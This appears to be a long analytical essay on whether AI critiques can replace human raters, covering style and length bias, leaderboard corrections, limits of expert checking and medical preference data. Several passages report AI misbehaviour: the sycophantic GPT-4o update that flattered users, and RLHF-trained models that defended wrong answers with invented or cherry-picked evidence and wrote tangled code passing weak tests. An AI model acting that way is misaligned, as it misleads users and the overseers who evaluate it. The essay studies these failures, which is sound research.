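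A bad critique is also easier to catch in mathematics, because following it usually leads to a wrong number. Following a bad critique of a memo might produce a more polished memo with the same legal error, and an AI judge could well prefer the polished version. The results of Critique-RL and on-policy critique distillation are therefore good evidence that critiques can help when a developer can check the outcome, but weak evidence that they help with long reports.

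Wang and colleagues and the EnGRICH researchers come closer, since they trained models on a broad mix of requests, many of them open-ended. But most were ordinary chat requests, not requests for twenty-page analyses, and AI judges graded most of the results. None of the four projects had people judge the final models' answers. None trained one model on a critic's verdicts and another on the verdicts of people who had read the same critiques, which would be the most direct test of whether the critic should replace the rater.

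## Whether raters reward style over substance

One argument for AI-written critiques is that people's preferences follow an answer's style, such as its length, layout and tone, more than its substance. Defenders of preference labels reply that some of this effect is noise, which averages out over many votes. They add that the rest may be legitimate taste, since a clear layout or friendly tone can make an answer more useful to the person who asked.

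Style may hide errors from raters. If raters overlook more mistakes in a confident answer than in a hesitant one, averaging their labels won't remove the bias, and training on those labels will produce models that sound confident whether or not they are right. An experiment can test this by changing the style of an answer and checking whether raters notice different errors.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

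*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) begins by examining what an overall score measures. Crowdworkers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic and stating something false. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The paper then estimates how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

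Refusals lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the user's request) lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

These weights don't show whether raters failed to notice factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind. For the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, and a second group marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

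Changing a model's tone can also change how many errors it actually makes, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'.

The crowdworkers underreported factual errors and inconsistencies, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any style instruction, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

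Complex language, by contrast, didn't hide factual errors in this experiment. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. Complexity did make answers seem less repetitive than they were.

This is good evidence that an assertive tone hides errors from raters and doesn't just appeal to their taste. It isn't conclusive, because the people who expected the effect also checked the answers. The researchers also had to leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction. They suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might do better than crowdworkers.

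More assertive answers also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the ratings. But at the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, trained on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality justifies, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

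Asking about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. In some of the pairs, the researchers included an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers were told to judge facts independently of the request, so they should have marked this answer as irrelevant but no less factual. Instead, they reported more factual errors in it. Their general impression of the answer seems to have affected their more specific judgments. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that its judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved the judgments of AI models, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

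### Correcting votes for style

Leaderboard operators try to measure the effect of style and subtract it. The research group LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, explained its method in *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality gap + style gap)))

The quality gap is the difference between the two models' scores. The style gap is a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The method divides the length difference by the answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

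Suppose quality favours B by 0.5 and style favours A by 0.8, both measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing). The net gap is 0.3 in A's favour, so A wins about 57% of the votes. Correcting for style leaves only the 0.5 in B's favour, so A would win about 38% and B would rank above A.

The fit estimates the weights from the votes. Raters compare models A and B many times, and sometimes A's answer is longer and sometimes B's is. If each model tends to do better when its answer is longer, the fit attributes that part of its success to length rather than to the model.

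The table shows how the correction changed some models' overall ranks in August 2024.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that tend to contain them.

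In 2025, Arena extended the correction to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped after the correction. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Developers can evidently tune a model to win votes, so style effects are harder to dismiss as noise.

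The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, found an even stronger pattern among users of the company's own chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Most of the comparisons came from everyday conversation, not professional work. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

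Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they took the wait as a sign of more careful thought, and it corrects for loading time as well. The operators of compar:IA, the French government's comparison platform, expected users to favour faster models.

Style effects also vary between tasks. In August 2025, Arena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. It therefore went back to ranking models on its search leaderboard without correcting for style while it studied the difference.

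### When longer answers are better

The correction treats everything that correlates with length as style, but length and quality can increase together. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

In the earlier example, A had a style advantage of 0.8. If 0.6 of this came from useful content that made its answers longer, A's content would be better than B's by 0.1, and A would deserve about 52% of the votes. The correction would still put A's share at 38% and rank B first. More votes wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same votes.

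The correction can also remove too little, because it subtracts only measured features. Assertiveness, which made errors harder for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to spot, is different from friendliness, and none of the features on Arena's lists measures it directly. The correction also adjusts the ranking of models but leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on those votes still has the original labels.

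Randomly varying an answer's length while keeping its content the same would separate the effect of length from the effect of content, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials. But it is difficult to change the length of a long answer without changing its content. When Yang and colleagues had a model lengthen the weaker legal answers, for example, the extra text may have included useful analysis.

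Another option is to check whether corrected rankings agree better with independent tests of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) makes this comparison using about 137,000 votes from compar:IA. It also estimates the effects of formatting, length and language together, and finds that many of them overlap. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning.

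Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, list the biases that the platform's operators expect in its votes. They think users may favour answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or have more emoji, even when the information is about equally good. Users may also give too much weight to an answer's opening, and some may vote without reading both answers carefully. These expectations are based partly on other research and are not measurements. Termignon and colleagues also accept that such biases are hard to separate from users' genuine preferences.

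Sometimes the user asks for a particular style. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, probably because some people ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Marking a model down for its tone in those cases would penalize it for following the request. In medicine, by contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer even when they were no better on safety. Whether a preference for style is taste or error depends on what the user needs, which votes don't record.

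### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

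Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions and later described the launch as the wrong call.

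The episode isn't a clean test of preference labels, because OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't report how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer instead of comparing two. Defenders of user feedback could argue that OpenAI asked for it too early, since people might judge flattering advice differently a month later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* partly supports them, saying that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

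Still, this error was systematic across ratings from a very large number of people, so averaging couldn't have removed it. Correcting for length and formatting wouldn't have removed it either, because a short, plain answer can be sycophantic. The best warning came from the testers who described their unease, even though they didn't identify the fault. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials go well.

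### Whether critiques escape the problem

Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't remove the preference for length. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 compare answers in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people favoured it slightly more. The effect weakened above 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers were more likely to contain gibberish.

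GPT-4 was worse than human raters at recognizing when neither answer was reliable. When raters had found invented claims in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Picking a winner isn't necessarily wrong, since one answer may be better despite its false claims. But Watts and colleagues also examined individual cases and found that GPT-4 was more easily misled than people were by invented claims presented confidently.

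Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did. They compared its choices with human labels from a public dataset of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed when the person had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when the person had chosen the shorter one. On their measure of this gap, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

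The dataset has only one human label for each pair, which weakens this result. If longer answers are usually better, labels that favour the shorter one are more likely to be human mistakes, and a good judge would disagree with them more often. The two studies also used different languages and kinds of answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether people or AI judges are more biased. GPT-4 is far behind the models that developers would use as judges today.

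Newer AI judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher on one set of questions. The study compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. In six-turn conversations, doubling the length was associated with ranking 3.00 places higher. Longer answers also scored higher on a rubric, so breaking the judgment into criteria didn't remove the association. As with the leaderboards, some of the association may reflect longer answers being better.

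Raters' choices between critiques also depend on style, which is one reason McAleese and colleagues used planted errors. Developers who train a critic on overall preferences between critiques may therefore reward style over substance in the critiques, just as raters can in the original answers.

Style affects raters less when the question is narrower, if they have something definite to compare the critique with. "Does this answer contain a factual error?" is narrow, but an assertive tone still influenced the answers of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, because they had to find any errors themselves. Tone is much less likely to affect the answer to "Does this critique point out that the program also opens files in `/safedir_private`?", because the rater already knows about that fault. A confident tone can still mislead the rater about the critique's other claims.

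## Whether raters can check what they are judging

Style influences raters more when they can't check the substance, and long answers take more time to check. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes two hours, or four hours for a rater comparing two such reports. A rater with ten minutes for one report can check three claims, and if one of the 40 is false, there is a 7.5% chance that it is among those three.

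Three minutes is optimistic for the reports that AI research tools now write. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 944 claims from 20 such reports. Experts spent more than 400 hours on it, or about 25 minutes per claim, including repeat reviews. The researchers focused on claims that were important or likely to be wrong, so an ordinary claim may take less time. But a hard one could take hours, often because it combined findings from several papers, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

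Some evaluations are done with this much care. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts spent over an hour on each comparison but still agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

### What raters rely on instead

A rater who has no time to check a claim can still see whether it has a citation. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 on the log-odds scale, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.273. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. But if voters had routinely opened the sources, irrelevant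 citations should have counted for much less.

Researchers seem harder to impress. In *SciArena* (2025), they voted on answers about scientific literature and clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found a slight preference for fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. In a smaller dataset, PhD-level raters also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, though a rater can spot that mismatch without opening any of the sources.

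Checking the sources does seem to affect how much people trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), when participants checked an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations. But people may still miss problems when they spend longer on an answer. Participants in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) spent more time on answers with references, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

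What people look for also depends on what they know. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to compare answers written by people and by the now-obsolete GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project.

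Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts cited completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for crowd workers, who were much more likely to decide on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts had more room to mention things because their explanations were about three times as long. But the difference is plausible, because judging whether an answer is complete takes subject knowledge that judging whether it is concise doesn't.

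One expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert chose the one that gave hormonal and environmental causes, but pointed out that both had left out genetics. A reader who didn't already know about the genetic cause would have found nothing in either explanation to suggest that it was missing.

Later work also found large differences between experts and crowd workers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy.

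### Training on judgments made in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to raters. The study used two small models that are far behind current ones. One answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

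Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, though just reading the passage would have taken about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. They had ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
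|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After training, raters' overall approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions about the passages, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory than before training.

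For the programs, the researchers used a stand-in for human judgment. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

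Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed whether this would happen in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the passage task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The software also cut the passages so short that the answering model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

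*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate real supervision, because people with limited time can't check long references either.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. It doesn't overturn the finding that raters accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. The experiment shows what can happen when a model learns from a judge that can't check its claims. The reward model couldn't check them at all, and a rater with ten minutes to judge 40 claims can barely do so.

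*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied with a model's answers but also increased unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language.

### Expert comparisons of research reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI studied much longer reports. They asked whether experts' preferences are a good way to validate ScholarQA-CS2, an automated benchmark for research reports on computer science. The benchmark uses a language model to score each report on whether it covers the necessary points, stays relevant, gives enough support for its claims, and cites sources that back the claims they are attached to.

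For each question, five experts, four of them with PhDs, read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each of 200 sets of three reports, and the researchers split the rankings into 600 pairs. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs.

That figure is less bad than it looks, because it counts as a disagreement any case where one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that a more lenient count raises agreement to 82.9%. They say it gives half credit for those cases, but even half credit for every disagreement would produce only 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Agreement also depended on how different the systems were, at 55.3% for the two best systems and 73.1% for a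 strong system and a weak one.

The benchmark's ranking of the six systems had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25. One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement, possibly because the researchers had reformatted its reports. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 when the researchers used only the pairs on which the experts agreed. These figures are rough because there were so few systems. Still, one expert's unusual verdict may decide the label for a single pair but has little effect on a ranking based on many comparisons.

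Overall preferences are also a poor guide to single qualities, because experts weigh those qualities differently. One expert's choices followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and support for claims. If one report covers more ground and the other supports its claims better, the two experts may prefer different reports even if they agree about both qualities, so their choices would not show whether the benchmark had scored coverage correctly.

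The researchers therefore also had experts judge each quality separately. The experts judged reports on existing questions in or close to their field (as "near experts") and on questions they had written about topics they knew very well (as "deep experts"). The table shows how often the benchmark's score for each quality agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their separate judgment of that quality.

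| Quality | Near experts, overall preference | Near experts, separate judgment | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, separate judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Enough support for claims | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that back their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Separate judgments matched the benchmark much better on coverage and relevance, but agreement on whether citations backed their claims changed little. The judgments were also slow, with each set of three reports now taking 90 minutes.

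The benchmark's overall score agreed with near experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts' preferences on 57.3%. With only 60 and 75 pairs, this difference could easily be chance. The two groups differed more clearly in a follow-up, where the researchers showed the experts 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the model about relevance, with the model's reasons where available. Both groups insisted on their own verdict in 15% to 17% of cases, but near experts more often switched to the model's verdict, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective.

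Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge resembles a near expert more than a deep expert. Agreement with human raters is therefore an ambiguous test, because the judge may agree most with raters who know less about the subject.

### More time, deeper expertise and narrower questions

Giving well-qualified people more time doesn't solve the problem. In the *DeepFact* study, PhD students checked reports answering research questions they had written, in areas where they had published. Their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The researchers had mixed in claims with known answers, mostly real sentences altered to make them false. Without AI help, the students classified 60.8% of these claims correctly.

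The final test set contains 143 such claims, 120 of them false. At 60.8% accuracy, the students made 56 mistakes, so even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they missed at least 33 false ones. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues saw annotators' performance fall as sessions went on, which limits how much extra time can help.

Deeper expertise helps raters check answers, but it is narrow. In the pilot, an expert in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more errors when checking a report about models that retrieve documents. A second opinion was less useful than expected, because experts from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first expert. This deference raises agreement but doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate.

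Asking about each quality separately can direct raters' attention but can't give them knowledge they lack, and it seems to work better for experts than for crowd workers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers' ratings didn't distinguish between the four qualities or follow the experts' ratings on any of them. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowd workers' general impression of an answer affected their judgment of its facts.

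### What makes a critique checkable

A critique can reduce how much a rater has to check. If a critic flags two of the 40 claims in a report, and each claim takes three minutes to check, the rater can check the flagged claims in six minutes instead of spending two hours on all 40. Huang and colleagues' experts did much better once AI agents gave them verdicts with evidence, eventually classifying 90.9% of the known claims correctly.

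A critique saves the rater no work if it is as hard to check as the answer. For example, a rater who reads "The report overstates the benefits of this drug" still has to check the medical literature. OpenAI's contractors could have the same problem with comments about little-used programming libraries.

Suppose a report says a trial found that a drug halves the risk of stroke. A checkable critique would quote that sentence and the trial's actual result, such as a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, and link to the page where the result appears. A contractor with no medical training can find both passages and see that the risk fell by a tenth, not a half.

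A critique should generally quote the part of the answer it objects to, give evidence, and describe a test that could show the critique is wrong. The details depend on the fault.

| Alleged fault | What the critique should contain | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | The faulty line, an input that triggers the bug and the correct output | Runs the program |
| A claim that its source doesn't support | The claim, the relevant passage from the source and a link | Reads the passage in context |
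| A wrong calculation | The figures, where they come from and the correct working | Repeats the calculation |
| A contradiction | Both passages | Compares them |
| An omission | The part of the request that calls for the missing point, and a source for it | Searches the answer for the point |

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI judge that works partly in this way. It links differences between two reports to passages in both. If a claim could affect the verdict, the judge checks the cited page, searches further if necessary, and records anything it couldn't resolve. A critique would also benefit from such a record, because raters could see which objections are still uncertain. The judge's verdict matched the human preference for 69 of 80 pairs of reports, but this doesn't show whether a contractor could verify its findings.

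Even with these details, some critiques are hard to check. Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers individual claims with excerpts from the cited sources. The researchers and the AI judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. When they disagreed, the AI was usually more lenient. It can be even harder to settle whether a report should have covered a particular topic, because that depends on what the reader needs.

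A genuine quotation can also mislead raters, even if they look it up, so they need to see the surrounding text. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with real but selectively chosen text. Raters also need a reason to check, since the *Search Arena* votes suggest that citations can impress people whether or not they support the claim. A developer could require raters to record what they found in the source, or what happened when they ran the test, before they accept a critique.

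Even when both of the critic's objections are correct, the rater has checked only two of the 40 claims. How far to trust the other 38 depends on how often the critic misses a fault, which the rater can't learn from the critique.

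## Whether rare, severe flaws are seen

Preference labels can fail to reveal a severe flaw in two ways. The rater may not notice it, so the label is wrong. Or the rater may notice it and vote against the answer, but the flaw is so rare that those votes barely change the average.

Even experts can miss rare, severe flaws. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) recounts that the company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, or about one in 91. All 53 had passed peer review, and more reviews of the same kind might well have missed the fabrications too. When raters do notice a flaw, their votes already contain that information, and the difficulty is finding it.

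### A flaw in one answer in a hundred

Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons when its answers are sound. One answer in a hundred has a severe flaw, such as a dangerous drug dose, and raters notice it often enough that these answers win only 20% of the time. The model's overall win rate is

0.99 × 55% + 0.01 × 20% = 54.65%

The flaw lowers the win rate by 0.35 percentage points, which is about 2.5 points on a leaderboard where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes.

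The number of comparisons needed to detect a drop of size d from a win rate p is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

The formula is for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With p = 0.55 and d = 0.0035, the developer needs about 160,000 comparisons. DSArena, the platform for comparing data analyses, collected 2,038 votes in four months. The formula also applies only if the developer already knows that the win rate would be exactly 55% without the flaw. A developer who has to measure that rate too, using a second version of the model, needs about 317,000 comparisons for each version.

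A more severe flaw would hardly change this. Even if the flawed answers lost every comparison, the overall win rate would still be 54.45%, because a vote against a dangerous dose counts the same as a vote against a clumsy paragraph. The developer could also offset the original loss without fixing the flaw, by making the other answers appealing enough to win 55.4% of the time.

The votes contain strong evidence of the flaw. In 10,000 comparisons, about 100 involve a flawed answer, and the model wins about 20 of these instead of 55. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the developer can see it only by picking out those 100 comparisons, which the labels don't identify. A reward model trains on individual answers rather than the average, but it would have to learn the pattern from 1% of the labels, a fifth of which favour the flawed answer.

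Looking for the flaw directly takes much less work. A random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one with the flaw, so a reader who can recognize it will probably find it.

### What clinicians preferred and what they scored as safe

*Preferred, Not Safer*, from August 2026, tests how well preferences reflect safety in medicine. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers counted a score of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning that the answer was misleading or unsafe in a clinically important way.

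The table shows the 12 models for which the paper gives results, from most to least preferred.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Also judged on heart tracings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
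| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, and one of the least preferred had one of the lowest. A hospital that picked the top model on this leaderboard would have had no warning of its high failure rate.

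However, the paper's text overstates the results in its table. It says that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every model's average for harmlessness is positive, and only Qwen VL Max, which ranks ninth, has a negative average for accuracy. The paper also contrasts the leader's 18.0% failure rate with 7.2% for a "more conservative model", but the model with that rate is Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred.

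A figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. If a higher number means a more preferred model, preferred models fail less often, which would undercut the paper's argument. If the figure uses ranks, with 1 as the most preferred, they fail more often. The table supports neither reading, because the correlation between preference score and failure rate across its 12 models is −0.06, which is practically zero.

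Even that may reflect the cases more than the models, because clinicians didn't judge all the models on the same cases. The five models that they also judged on electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) have the five highest rates of accuracy failures. Of the electrocardiogram answers, 86.9% failed on accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this problem and warn against using the table to compare models directly.

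A severe flaw that is rare overall may be very common in one type of case. Answers about electrocardiograms failed on harmlessness or accuracy 89.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for answers about endocrinology. An average can hide such a flaw, but a developer who breaks the results down by specialty can find it without 160,000 comparisons.

### Whether clinicians voted against their own safety scores

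Individual votes are better evidence than the table of models, because in each one a clinician compared two answers that they also scored. The paper analyses 5,168 such comparisons.

| The clinician's scores for the two answers | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer scored higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Both scored the same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Chosen answer scored lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

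When the two answers' harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. This is good evidence that clinicians seldom ignore a danger they have noticed. The researchers emphasize that the chosen answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of comparisons, but in most of these the two answers had equal harmlessness scores.

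When two answers have equal safety scores, a vote between them doesn't show whether either is safe. If both score +2, both are safe, but if both score −2, a dangerous answer wins. Similarly, the 4.0% of votes for the less safe answer could reflect choices between good and very good answers or between good and dangerous ones, and the paper doesn't separate these cases.

The researchers also compared how well different features predicted the votes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.551. The paper's "surface features" (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. Refusals and advice to escalate a case barely predicted the votes.

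The small difference between 0.551 and 0.588 is weak evidence that style outweighed safety. Clinicians scored clarity and completeness, and in medicine a complete answer may be one that mentions the warning sign of a stroke. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than the combined score.

To make the leaderboard safer, the researchers reversed every vote for an answer that the clinician had scored lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the models' ranking, although it would affect at most 6.1% of votes in the comparisons above. Reversing votes does not address pairs in which both answers are dangerous.

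It also can't correct for flaws that clinicians didn't notice. The votes and the safety scores came from the same people, so a drug interaction they overlooked would affect neither. Clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which suggests that some saw errors that others missed.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments provide more direct evidence about flaws that raters miss. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

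CriticGPT had learned to critique only code, and most of the answers weren't code, so the result is encouraging for its use on other kinds of work. The 6% figure means that about one "flawless" answer in 17 looked poor to another rater even without a critic.

The two percentages differ in which answers people reviewed as well as in whether they saw a critique, so they don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as likely to find a flaw. Suppose 6% of "flawless" answers have a flaw that a second rater would notice unaided. If the critic flags a quarter of all the answers, including every one of those, then 24% of the flagged answers have such a flaw, and reviewers would find it without reading the critiques.

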